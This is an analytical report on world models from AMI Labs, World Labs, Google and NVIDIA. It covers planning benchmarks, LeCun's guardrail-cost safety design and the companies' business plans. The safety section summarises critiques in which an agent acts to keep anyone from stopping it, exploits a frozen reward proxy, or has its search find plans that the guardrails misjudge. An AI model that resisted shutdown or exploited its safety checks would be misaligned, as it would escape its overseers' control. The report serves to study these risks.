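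Cui and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a planner steers a point to a target on a plane. The model receives a list of numbers, some giving the point's position and speed and the rest only noise. One version learned to predict the next representation, and the other learned to predict the next list, including the noise. They did about equally well on short, easy tasks. As the tasks grew longer and the noise counted for more, the version that predicted representations did better, most clearly when reaching the target took about 25 decisions.

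This confirms LeCun's argument as it applies to models that make a single guess. The rival model learned by minimising squared error, which produces the grey ball, and did not sample from the possible outcomes. The experiment's "noise level" also set how much weight training gave to reproducing the noise, so raising it in effect increased the penalty for failing at an impossible task.

A second experiment by the same team suggests that representations can leave out too much detail. The team modified DINO-WM, which plans with the output of a network's twelfth layer, by adding the output of an earlier layer, which usually keeps more detail. On the block-pushing task Push-T, success rose from 64.0% to as much as 77.3% at the shortest of three planning distances, and from 6.7% to as much as 14.0% at the longest. Giving the planner two copies of the twelfth layer's output hardly helped, so the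 gain came from the extra information, not the larger size.

### Direct comparisons

Testing the last step, that predicting representations is the better basis for acting, requires comparing the two kinds of model on the same task. The *V-JEPA 2* paper, from Meta's team, reports an early comparison. Assran and colleagues took a Cosmos video generator with 7 billion parameters, which NVIDIA had trained on 20 million hours of video, and trained it further on the robot recordings in Droid so that it would respond to a robot's movements. They then used it in place of V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor on a robot arm in one laboratory, with the same search method and kind of goal pictures.

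| Task, ten attempts each | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each movement, scoring 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. Cosmos took four minutes, although it scored only 80 candidates per round. Cosmos therefore took about 0.3 seconds per candidate, roughly 150 times as long as V-JEPA 2-AC's 0.002 seconds.

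The difference in speed is real and matters for controlling a robot, but the difference in success is harder to interpret. Cosmos searched a tenth as many candidate movements, so it may have failed because it missed good ones, not because it predicted badly. The team believed this was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and they had to adjust its training to make it work at all. Cosmos also scores candidates in a compressed space, so even this test does not compare representations with raw pixels.

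*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares two much more closely matched models. Its JEPA-style model and its generative model use the same frozen image encoder, training data and verbal descriptions of actions, and their predictors are about the same size, at 0.8 billion parameters. The JEPA-style model makes a single prediction of the next representation, while the generative model samples one, starting from noise. After up to 12 hours of training on eight processors, the JEPA-style model reached an average planning score of 59.4%, and the generative model's best was 48.0%. The JEPA-style model also planned 13.9 times faster than the generative model did with five rounds of noise removal, and 2.9 times faster than it did with one.

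Both models predict the same representations, so this experiment isolates the choice between making a single guess and sampling. It provides little evidence about predicting pixels, although Song and colleagues present it as a comparison of latent and generative world models. The single-guess model performed better, but most of the tasks were simulations in which an action has essentially one outcome, so the sampler's ability to represent several outcomes was of little use. The sampler may also have needed more rounds. The team did not test it with 50, which would have taken about 25 days on eight processors.

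The gap nearly disappears when the networks output movements directly instead of searching for them. Song and colleagues turned their model into a policy and compared it with Cosmos Policy, which NVIDIA researchers built from a video generator. Their policy succeeded in 97.7% of trials on one set of simulated robot tasks, compared with 97.3% for Cosmos Policy, and in 57.3% on another, compared with 56.0%. The policy based on representations was again faster, by a factor of more than five.

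An older comparison tested whether the models' predictions reflect basic physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) borrowed a method from research on infants, who look longer at impossible events. The researchers showed each model pairs of videos that differed in one respect. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out again in only one. A model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

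V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, picked out the impossible video in 98%, 66% and 62% of pairs on three sets of tests. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, and two language models from 2024 that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks. Even a V-JEPA trained on about a week of video did better than chance.

LeCun, Rabbat and their co-authors write that the results do not mean that pixel models cannot learn intuitive physics. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 had different training data and somewhat different tasks, and VideoMAEv2 makes a single prediction, so V-JEPA was again compared with the kind of model that blurs. V-JEPA was also weakest on the physics a robot would need most. It clearly recognised that objects persist and keep their shape, but a version of it did not significantly beat untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each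 other.

The comparisons support a narrower conclusion than LeCun's. For an agent that has to search through many possible actions, predicting representations is much faster and at least as successful in the tests so far. For a policy that outputs movements directly, it improves success slightly or not at all. None of these published comparisons tests a representation model against a strong video generator of equal size, with the same data and equally thorough search, on tasks where chance plays a large part. The argument about unpredictable detail should matter most on such tasks.

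### Why the scores do not share a scale

V-JEPA 2-AC grasped a cup in 60% of attempts, VideoPoet scored 29.5% on Physics-IQ, and raters preferred World Labs' Atlas to a rival in 75% of comparisons. These percentages are not comparable because they come from different tasks, measure different things and have different baselines. A JEPA cannot be tested on Physics-IQ because it produces no video. A Marble scene would fail the test because nothing in the scene moves, but an architect who wants to look round a room doesn't need movement. A robot's success rate depends on the search method, the camera and the gripper as well as the world model.

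Even models of the same type can predict about equally well but differ in how often they succeed at a task. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that copies of a JEPA-style model with prediction errors within 8% of one another solved between 78% and 92% of Push-T problems. The researchers measured those errors on an expert's movements, whereas a planner also tries many movements that no expert would make. They trained only three copies, so the size of the spread is uncertain.

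*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which an agent earns high rewards although its model predicts badly even a few steps ahead. The agent, TD-MPC2, learns its policy and its model together, and the policy can make up for the model's mistakes. When the researchers had it plan with the model alone, its rewards on two balancing tasks dropped sharply. A JEPA planner like V-JEPA 2-AC has no such policy, so its success rate reflects the quality of its model more directly.

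*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends judging models that predict representations by whether their predictions keep the information needed for planning and control. That test suits an agent, but it would not measure what Marble and Genie 3 do best. Comparing the predicted states directly would be fairer, but it requires access to those states. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* found that only 6 of 163 systems let a program look up an object's location or physical properties while the system is running.

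## AMI Labs' claim that its systems will be controllable and safe

AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among its four aims, and on its website it promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun (2024) gave the same aim before the company existed, in slides for a talk at Harvard, adding "By design, not by fine-tuning." In a Paris talk while he was at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that language models depend on fine-tuning for safety.

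Fine-tuning is further training that can make harmful outputs rarer. But unless the developer adds a separate filter, nothing checks an output against a rule before it appears. LeCun wants an agent that checks every action against rules before taking it.

### The cost and guardrail design

The design comes from LeCun's 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) previewed it as a system of six modules, three of which are mainly responsible for choosing an action. The actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the cost module rates that outcome with one number, the agent's "discomfort". The agent carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.

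The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot or the violation of a hard-coded rule. Engineers build it in, and training cannot change it. The *critic* is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent often has to act to find out what its designers reward. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the design, points out that the cost function in this design is known, so the agent can predict an action's cost without taking the action.

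In the April 2026 slides, LeCun applies a task cost to the final predicted state and guardrail costs to the states along the way. One way to write this is:

total cost = C(z(T)) + λ × [G(z(1)) + G(z(2)) + … + G(z(T))]

z(t) is the predicted representation after t steps, C is the task cost, G is the guardrail cost and λ is the weight of the guardrail. The planner looks for the actions with the lowest total. A guardrail can also be a hard constraint. In that case the planner minimises C alone, but rejects any plan in which G is above zero at any step.

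For example, a robot arm might have to fetch a cup from a table where a person is sitting. C is the cup's distance in centimetres from its destination when the plan ends. G, the guardrail cost, is how many centimetres the arm comes inside a 50-centimetre limit around the person. The direct route passes 20 centimetres from the person at one step, so its guardrail cost is 30.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 0.2 |
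|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Detour | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The arm takes the detour when λ = 1 and reaches past the person when λ = 0.2. If a chair blocks the detour, the arm reaches past the person even when λ = 1, because 30 is less than 100. Under a hard constraint, it would wait instead.

### What "by construction" covers

LeCun expects such systems to be safe by construction, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. The reasoning is that every action comes from a search that compares options only by a cost function, so the system cannot pursue a goal that is not in that function.

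That is correct, within limits, and useful. The robot's owner can change the limit from half a metre to a metre without retraining the world model. After an accident, an engineer can look up which costs the planner predicted. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher and the design's most detailed critic, also sees an advantage in knowing which component is the world model and which is the critic, even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside them.

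But the planner minimises a predicted cost. The person at the table is safe only if the costs reflect what people want, the guardrail can be computed from the representation, the predictions are accurate for the plans the search evaluates, and the search never violates the guardrail to make progress on the task.

### Stating the goal correctly

An arm could obey the half-metre rule and still pour hot tea over the table, because the rule does not cover what is in the cup. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a cost function based only on collisions may omit force, spills, dropped objects and closeness to people.

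In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that more capable agents would make such omissions far more dangerous. The 2022 paper suggests intrinsic costs for hunger (a low battery), pain and a lack of new experiences. A robot that plans far enough ahead could lower its expected hunger by making sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Removing the hunger cost would not solve the problem, because an agent whose goal is to design a better solar cell has similar reasons to keep running and gain control. AI safety researchers call this tendency *instrumental convergence*.

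The paper also suggests cost functions that would make an agent kind, for instance by rewarding it when it perceives joy in people nearby. Byrnes imagines that developers might build such a function by having people score video frames for joy, praise and human company, training a network to predict the scores, and then freezing the network. That network might give its highest scores to a room of people strapped to beds, on heroin drips, thanking the machine. Byrnes considers a failure of this general kind fairly likely.

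The paper describes these costs in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess at the method, and his example may not match what LeCun had in mind. The objection also matters less for the industrial controllers AMI hopes to build, which have few possible actions and no opportunity to manipulate anyone. It matters much more for the general-purpose agents LeCun describes as the long-term goal. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, written in reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture instead of defending it as it stands.

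### Computing a guardrail from a representation

G takes the representation z as its input, but no single number in z is the distance to a person, so someone has to train another network to extract that information. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pixels to Proofs* for a model similar to LeWorldModel. They generated images of permitted and forbidden situations, labelled them using the simulator's rules, and trained a small classifier to tell the two kinds of situation apart from their representations.

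A guardrail of this kind is learned from examples, much like the good behaviour of a fine-tuned language model. The remaining difference is that the planner applies the guardrail before acting. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than "by design, not by fine-tuning" suggests.

In the discussion of the 2023 post, Byrnes also pointed out that the intrinsic cost is supposed never to change, but the representation it takes as input may change as the world model learns. The fixed rule could then give wrong results. Nath and colleagues avoid this by freezing the encoder, but the robot then cannot learn to detect a hazard that the encoder misses.

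A classifier also cannot recover information that the encoder has dropped. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a representation, in which case the guardrail has to treat them alike. A model that encodes single frames could confuse a person leaning towards the arm with one leaning away. Nath and colleagues reduce this risk by having the model also predict the change from one representation to the next.

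Learned guardrails are useful for rules that are hard to write down. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user can specify what to avoid by supplying an image. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a real robot that has to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Its world model, a version of DINO-WM, learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations in which sweets ended up on the table. Developers cannot collect examples of injuries by letting them happen, so they would have to use dummies or simulations, which may not accurately represent real injuries.

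### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A guardrail that is right on average can still fail, because the planner picks the plan that scores best, which may be one the guardrail missed. Suppose the planner prefers short plans and considers 800 for the robot arm, 500 of which pass too close to the person. If the guardrail catches 99% of those 500, five dangerous plans get through. Safe plans have to go around the person, so the shortest remaining plan may well be one of those five, and the planner would then choose it.

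Byrnes makes the same argument about the critic. If it wrongly rates a few strange plans as excellent, an agent that searches widely enough will find them. Searching harder can therefore make the agent less safe unless the model improves too.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how errors in the world model can also carry over into the guardrail, when the guardrail is a safety function trained on the model's predictions. In Jia and colleagues' tests on Metaworld, the model's predictions were too poor to distinguish success from failure much better than chance, so a guardrail that depended on them would give little protection.

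One remedy is to keep the planner away from situations unlike those in the model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) presents a system that measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions, treats very uncertain ones as failures, and steers the robot away from them. This conflicts with another of AMI's ambitions, described in LeCun's slides, to build agents that can accomplish new tasks without prior training. Byrnes expects the most obvious versions of this remedy to cripple an agent's ability to learn and do research. That limit could be less of a problem for a factory controller than for a household robot.

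### Making the search respect the limit

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues point out in *JEPA-Shield* (2026) that finite penalties do not guarantee that a planner will obey a constraint, as the blocked detour shows. Rejecting every unsafe candidate plan may not be enough either, because some planners average the good plans they find. If one safe route passes to the left of a person and another to the right, their average may lead straight into the person. LeCun's slides describe guardrails as costs, while the phrase "subject to safety guardrails" suggests hard constraints. AMI has not said publicly how its planners will enforce the guardrails.

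*JEPA-Shield* is also the most direct test so far of guardrails on a JEPA. The team, from two American universities and Toyota, used a frozen LeWorldModel to park simulated vehicles from camera images, with four additions:

1. One network turns the predicted representations into the vehicle's future positions and angles. It learned to do so from recordings labelled with the true positions.
2. Another network marks the unsafe areas in the current image.
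3. The team measures the largest prediction error on each of a set of test drives, and widens every predicted path accordingly. With 99 drives and a target of 95%, it would use the 95th-smallest of these errors. If that were 12 centimetres, the planner would allow for 12 centimetres of error.
4. The planner keeps an action only if the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards. It checks the final, averaged plan in the same way.

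On the hardest task, parking a tractor with a trailer, the planner without this shield broke a safety rule in 34.4% of trials and parked successfully in 60.4%. With the shield, it broke none and succeeded in 82.3%. The shielded planner had no violations in 288 trials across all three tasks. This is strong evidence that the shield helps, although a true violation rate of about 1% could produce the same result.

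The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the test results suggest. It assumes that new situations resemble the test drives and that the vehicle follows its plan without replanning. It also does not hold for all the plans the search examines simultaneously, so a search that tends to choose plans the model gets wrong could still undermine it. The method also assumes that obstacles stand still, but a person at a table moves.

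*JEPA-Shield* therefore supports LeCun's idea of checking plans against guardrails. It gives less support to the idea that an abstract representation is enough, because Kim and colleagues had to convert the representation back into positions and shapes before they could check anything.

Nath and colleagues apply the constraint in representation space. They estimate how far each prediction could be wrong and require the whole range of likely outcomes to stay on the permitted side of the classifier. They would allow a 1% chance of an error beyond the estimated range at each step to limit the chance over a ten-step plan to 10%. They tested the method in simulation and on hardware, with rules such as a limit on the height of a cube, and report that it was safer and reached more goals than earlier planners. Like *JEPA-Shield*, it offers a probability of safety rather than a guarantee.

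Neither team belongs to AMI, which has published no test of a guardrail. *H-JEPA*, the company's first paper, measures how well a planner reaches its goals, as do the planning results in LeCun's slides.

### LeCun's replies

The 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour as it learns. But this requirement would also preserve a cost function that was bad from the start.

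LeCun's broader reply is that safety is an engineering problem. Digital Watch reports that he compares the risk to that of aeroplanes, which careful design and regulation have made safe. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands complete proof of safety before research begins. But aviation also depends on extensive testing, and AMI has not yet published any tests of its guardrails. The comparison also misses Byrnes's point about search, since a planner may in effect look for plans that its guardrail misjudges, whereas an aeroplane does not look for weather that will break it.

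LeCun also argues that his approach is safer than language models, which he considers intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a summary of a May 2026 interview. At Brown University he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He could be right that planning with guardrails is safer than acting without them, even if the guardrails sometimes fail. That would justify "safer", a weaker claim than "safe by construction".

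### Safety at World Labs and Google DeepMind

Neither rival made a comparable claim for its world models, which generate scenes or video and do not choose an agent's actions. World Labs' announcement of Marble mainly described its features. In its later work on robots, World Labs uses simulation to find a policy's failures before the policy runs on hardware.

When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, it acknowledged that an open-ended model which responds in real time raises new safety problems, and it limited who could use the model. This precaution addresses what people might generate rather than what a machine might do, which is the subject of AMI's claim. DeepMind's robotics team worked on a problem closer to AMI's when it used Veo to search for dangerous robot behaviour. A similar simulator could also be used to test AMI's guardrails.

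## How each group planned to make money

AMI Labs had nothing to sell when it set out its plans in January 2026. World Labs was already charging for Marble, Google offered Genie as part of an expensive subscription, and NVIDIA gave its world models away to developers who would need chips to run them. Most robot and driving companies kept their models for their own machines. At the end of that month, the groups stood as follows:

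| Group | What it sold | To whom | Who paid for the research | What it gave away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Nothing yet | Later: industry, healthcare, makers of robots and wearable devices | Investors, once they agreed terms | Nothing yet, but it promised papers and code |
| World Labs | Marble, by subscription and through an interface for developers | Designers, makers of films and games, robot developers | Investors and subscribers | A few scenes a month |
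| Google | A subscription that included Project Genie | Adults in the United States | Google's other businesses | The published design of the first Genie |
| NVIDIA | Chips | Most companies that train AI models | Chip sales | The Cosmos models |
| 1X, Waymo and Wayve | A household robot, taxi rides and driving software | Households, passengers and carmakers | Investors or a parent company | Some technical reports |

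### AMI Labs' first billion dollars

LeCun began looking for money before the company had a website. Smith reports that in December 2025 he was seeking €500 million (about $586 million) at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. Smith compares this with the valuations of Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators ($4 billion), and Quantexa, a British data company ($2.6 billion). Both already had customers, while AMI had no product or revenue.

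In March 2026 AMI announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, or about €890 million according to its statement in Pulse 2.0's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI)*. Bloomberg puts the valuation at $3.5 billion before the new money. With it, the company was worth $4.53 billion on paper, so the new investors own about 23% (1.03 / 4.53). They would own about 14% if AMI had raised only $586 million at the same price. Investors seem to have offered more money at the December price, although Smith does not specify whether the December valuation included the money AMI hoped to raise.

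The investors' stake pays off only if AMI becomes very valuable. For the stake to be worth ten times what they paid, AMI must be worth about $45 billion, or more if it issues new shares in later rounds. An investor who sees a one-in-ten chance of that, and otherwise expects to lose everything, only breaks even on average. Futurum Group's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* concludes that the investors are paying mainly for scientific credibility and the chance of a large long-term success, which seems right because AMI had little else to offer them.

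Some of the backers could also become customers. Bloomberg names NVIDIA, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, along with several venture capital funds. Global Finance adds Toyota, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Groupe Industriel Marcel Dassault, the holding company of the French family behind Dassault aircraft. Singapore EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup* adds the Singapore state investor Temasek and the internet company Sea, where AMI's Singapore head used to work. Samsung makes wearable devices and Toyota runs factories, and AMI lists both fields among its intended applications. But investing in AMI doesn't commit a company to buying from it, and a small stake is also a cheap way for a large manufacturer to follow a new technology.

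### No date for a first product

Statements about AMI's timetable seem to conflict. LeCun told Wired in March that the company planned to release its first models "quickly", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Futurum Group says AMI's research will take years, and reports that LeBrun, the chief executive, warned against expecting revenue within six months, as with a typical applied-AI start-up.

Both can be true if the first models are for researchers. In October 2026, seven months after the funding, AMI released the code for H-JEPA, which other scientists can build on but which isn't a product that a factory manager could install. LeCun's longest forecast was about human-level AI. He told MIT Technology Review in January that it would not arrive within two years and still required major conceptual advances. A program that helps run a steelworks needs far less than human-level intelligence,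 so his forecast doesn't indicate when AMI will release its first product either.

AMI has not disclosed its spending, which will determine how long its investors can wait. A billion dollars would last ten years at $100 million a year, but little more than three at $300 million. Wages were a small expense in March, when the company had twelve employees, but computing could become a much larger one. In Meta's RoboJEPA experiments, pushing an object to a target required about a hundred times as much training as reaching a position. If AMI's models improve at a similar rate, turning a good demonstration into a useful product could cost far more than the demonstration did.

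### Nabla, factories and smart glasses

AMI's first partner is Nabla, which AMI's chief executive used to run and still chairs. Smith reports that Nabla will get first access to AMI's world models and hopes to use them in healthcare systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* describes a more modest use, simulating how a busy medical workplace operates to reduce the mental load on staff.

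Nabla gives AMI a place to try its models, but a partnership between two companies with the same person at the top is weak evidence of demand elsewhere. AMI's research also fits Nabla's product only loosely, because Nabla's assistant works with doctors' conversations and notes, while LeCun's group has mostly tested its models on video and simulated objects. However, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that he was involved in a project using a JEPA to model complex physical and clinical phenomena, so AMI may have more to offer Nabla than one would expect from the published robot work.

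Factories fit the technology better. In that interview, LeCun gave the examples of a jet engine, a steelworks and a chemical plant, each with thousands of sensors. In his view, no existing technique can model such a system as a whole, but a world model could learn to do so from the sensor data. An action-conditioned version would predict how the plant responds when an operator changes a valve or furnace setting, and a planner could then search for better settings.

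Even a 2% cut in energy costs would save €2 million a year at a plant that spends €100 million, and the owner might pay AMI a good part of that. The owner would want strong evidence first, because one bad setting could ruin a batch or damage equipment. Refineries and chemical plants have also used predictive controllers for decades, usually with a separate model for each piece of equipment, and AMI has to beat those by enough to justify the risk of replacing them.

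AMI's profits will depend heavily on how much work each new plant requires. SiliconANGLE reports that AMI's long-term goal is one general-purpose world model that can automate tasks in many industries. If such a model needs only a few days of data from a new factory, AMI can sell it many times at little extra cost. If every factory needs months of work by AMI's engineers, the company becomes a consultancy with unusually high research costs. V-JEPA 2-AC worked in two laboratories that were not in its training data, which is encouraging, but both used a familiar kind of robot arm and were far more alike than a steelworks and a jet engine.

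LeCun also described smart glasses that watch what the wearer is doing and help by predicting the next step. Meta, his former employer, sells smart glasses. He told the magazine that Meta could be AMI's first client because its work on language models does not compete directly with AMI's, though he added "we'll see". Meta had already declined to invest in AMI.

### A supplier that is neither American nor Chinese

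LeCun's other argument to customers was AMI's location. He told MIT Technology Review that industry and governments badly want a credible frontier AI company that is neither American nor Chinese, and that this demand would work in AMI's favour.

LeCun argues that AI is becoming a platform, like an operating system, and that most platforms end up open source, meaning that anyone can use and change the code. American companies have become more secretive as competition has grown. Chinese companies have released their models openly, so universities and start-ups outside the United States have largely adopted Chinese ones. LeCun imagines a future in which people get most of their information through AI assistants and have to choose between closed American models and open Chinese ones that need adjusting before they will answer questions about Tiananmen Square in 1989. He wants many different assistants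 for the same reason that a country needs many newspapers. SBS Swiss Business School (2026) says AMI aims to build an open platform that people everywhere can adapt to their own language and culture.

This is a good argument for open language models, but AMI is not building a chatbot. A model that predicts the temperature of a furnace doesn't answer questions about Tiananmen Square or need cultural adaptation. AMI would do better to argue from the other reasons governments and manufacturers have to want a European supplier. A factory's sensor data can reveal trade secrets, and a foreign supplier might lose permission to serve the factory during a trade dispute.

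Its independence also has limits. NVIDIA, Bezos and Schmidt are American investors, although the new investors together own less than a quarter of the company. A government worried about dependence will also ask whose chips the models run on, and American companies design the leading chips.

### Papers, code and secrecy

AMI Labs promises on its website to work with academic researchers through "open publications and open source". LeCun said in January that many venture capitalists like this idea because small start-ups cannot afford to train their own models, and depending on a closed model is a strategic risk for them.

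Those start-ups would use AMI's free models but might not become customers. A company that gives away its main product has to sell something else, such as hosting, technical support or versions adapted to one client. It can also release older models for free and charge for the best. AMI has not said which it will do. By March, SiliconANGLE, citing TechCrunch, had reported a narrower promise, that AMI would open-source *some* of its technology.

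In September 2026 TechCrunch reported on secrecy at AMI. A month later the company published *H-JEPA* with its code, so it had not abandoned open research. AMI has reasons for both secrecy and openness. Papers help it recruit academics, several of whom still hold university posts. But until AMI has customers, its unpublished knowledge is nearly all it has to protect. Deciding what to release will be harder once it has a model that a manufacturer would pay for.

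### World Labs: about a dollar and a half a room

World Labs had a conventional business by comparison. When it opened Marble to everyone in November 2025, TechCrunch listed four plans:

| Price per month | Scenes per month | Price per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 4 | 0 |
| $20 | 12 | $1.67 |
| $35 | 25 | $1.40 |
| $95 | 75 | $1.27 |

Only Marble's two most expensive plans allowed commercial use. From 21 January 2026, developers could also generate Marble scenes from their own programs. The research firm Sacra, in its analysis *AMI's Research-First Slows Data*, considers this early start an advantage over AMI because developers already have something to build on.

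Marble also keeps one operating cost low, because World Labs has to generate each world only once, after which each visitor's own computer can draw it. If a thousand people each spent ten minutes in the same virtual kitchen, a system like Genie 3 would have to generate 10,000 minutes of video, or 14.4 million frames at 24 frames a second.

A customer who has exported a scene no longer needs World Labs, so subscription income depends on a steady demand for new scenes. Supporting a research laboratory at these prices also takes a great many customers. A million people on the $35 plan would bring in $420 million a year, but few people need 25 new 3D rooms every month.

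Larger customers could pay more, and World Labs had begun to find some. The simulation company Lightwheel was using Marble to make scenes for robots to practise in. According to NVIDIA's December tutorial, building such a scene by hand often took weeks, so a robot developer could afford far more than $1.40 for one. World Labs moved further into this market in July 2026 by buying SceniX, which added the moving objects that Marble's rooms lack.

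Meanwhile, investors paid for most of the work. According to Futurum Group, World Labs raised $230 million at a valuation of $1 billion when it launched in August 2024. According to Emergent's *World Models AI*, it raised another $1 billion in February 2026, including $200 million from Autodesk, which makes 3D design software used by architects and film studios. Autodesk invested to bring world models into 3D design work. That made it more useful than a purely financial backer, because architects and film studios were the kind of buyers World Labs needed for Marble.

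The chipmaker AMD was another investor. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) describes the company investing in an earlier round as well as the latest one, helping to make World Labs' models run efficiently on its processors, and supporting the models' sale. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, appeared on stage with Li at the CES trade show in January 2026. The two companies' relationship was already unusually close, though neither said anything that month to suggest a takeover.

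### The sale to AMD

On 28 September 2026 AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares. It was AMD's second-largest acquisition ever, according to Lilly's *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (2026). The companies expected the deal to take until the end of the year, but AMD announced on 16 November that it was complete (EconoTimes, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*, 2026). Li became executive vice-president and chief scientist of AMD and reports to Su (Evertiq, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026).

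Because AMD paid in shares, World Labs' owners exchanged a stake in a small company for a stake in a large one. The $8.2 billion figure dates from the announcement. The value the owners received depends on AMD's share price when the deal closed, unless the contract adjusted the number of shares to compensate.

*AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes a post in which Li gave her reasons for the acquisition. She wrote that without "a focused hardware effort, AI is hobbled in efficiency" and scale and, for World Labs' purposes, stays "trapped in the digital world". The two companies had worked since 2025 on training and running World Labs' models on AMD's chips, and she said this had shown them how well their hardware, software and models fitted together.

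AMD's reasons were similar. Gibson (2026), in *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*, reports that AMD wants World Labs' researchers to help it design hardware, software and systems for emerging models. Chips take years to develop, so a chipmaker has to guess what kind of AI its customers will be running when a new chip is ready. A team that builds such models can improve that guess. Oreskovic adds that the deal helps AMD compete with NVIDIA, which was already building its own world models.

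Neither side gave sales of 3D rooms as a main reason for the deal, and those sales would hardly justify the price, which equals almost twenty years of income from the million subscribers imagined above. World Labs has not published its sales, so they may have been growing fast, but AMD seems to have paid mainly for the researchers and what they know. The price may not show what another buyer would have paid, because AMD was already an investor and technical partner, and Li calls Su a great friend.

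The sale was very profitable for World Labs' investors. The company had raised about $1.23 billion in the two rounds, close to the "roughly $1 billion" that Oreskovic reports, and AMD offered more than six times that. But the sale is little evidence of whether the January plan would have worked, because World Labs was sold before it had to show that enough people would buy 3D content to support the company.

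World Labs kept releasing products until its deal with AMD closed, and opened Atlas to everyone four days before. Its customers now depend on AMD's plans. One of the clearest uses of Marble was to supply kitchens for Isaac Sim, the robot simulator made by NVIDIA, AMD's main rival. The exported files will still work there, because splats and meshes are common formats. But AMD has little reason to spend money on making NVIDIA's simulator more attractive, and future tools may well favour AMD's own chips.

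### Google: a feature for subscribers and a tool for its own teams

In January 2026 Google offered Project Genie only as part of AI Ultra, a plan that cost $249.99 a month in the United States and also included Google's most capable language models and video generator. Few people would pay that much just for 60-second sessions in generated worlds. Google included Genie to make the whole plan more attractive, so even Google would find it hard to calculate how much income the model brought in.

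Limiting access to the most expensive plan also kept costs down, because every session needs its own computing power. A free version would have drawn many users and been very costly to run.

Google hoped to make more money by using Genie within the company. If agents can learn by practising in Genie's worlds, or if testing them there exposes their faults before release, Google will earn money through those agents. Waymo, which earns its money from taxi passengers, could use its version of Genie to find faults in its software, such as braking too late when a mattress falls off a lorry. Correcting these faults would benefit passengers and might let Waymo open in a new city sooner. Neither company has said whether Waymo pays to use Genie.

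Google kept to this plan for the rest of 2026. It released Genie 4 to the same AI Ultra subscribers in November and was testing it on robots.

### NVIDIA: free models that need chips

NVIDIA spent heavily on its Cosmos world models, gave them away and expected to earn the money back from chips. Chips and world models are what economists call complements, products that people use together, like printers and ink. A company that sells one gains when the other becomes cheaper.

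The apple-and-bowl experiment shows how this creates demand. NVIDIA's team had to generate 500 videos and then train the robot's policy on six times as much data as before, and both steps need processors. A developer who also tests policies in a Cosmos simulation needs processors for every trial. Emergent, a software vendor, lists the robot maker Figure AI, the taxi company Uber and the Chinese carmaker XPENG as Cosmos users on a marketing page, but gives no details of how much they use it.

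NVIDIA also doesn't need to favor one technical approach, because all of them need chips. It invested in AMI, whose founder rejects video generators, but it also publishes video generators itself, and Oreskovic reports that it is a partner of Wayve. The biggest risk to NVIDIA is an approach that needs few chips. LeWorldModel trained on a single graphics processor in a few hours, and V-JEPA 2-AC scored each possible movement about 150 times faster than a planner built on Cosmos. If AMI makes robots work with that little computing, NVIDIA will sell less hardware per robot. It might still earn more overall, because people would probably buy many more robots if they were cheaper.

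AMD has now bought a similar position. Su said the deal would "strengthen the open AI ecosystem", which might mean AMD will release World Labs' models openly, as NVIDIA does with Cosmos. Before the deal, Marble and Atlas were commercial products, and World Labs disclosed little about how they worked.

### Robots, taxis and driving software

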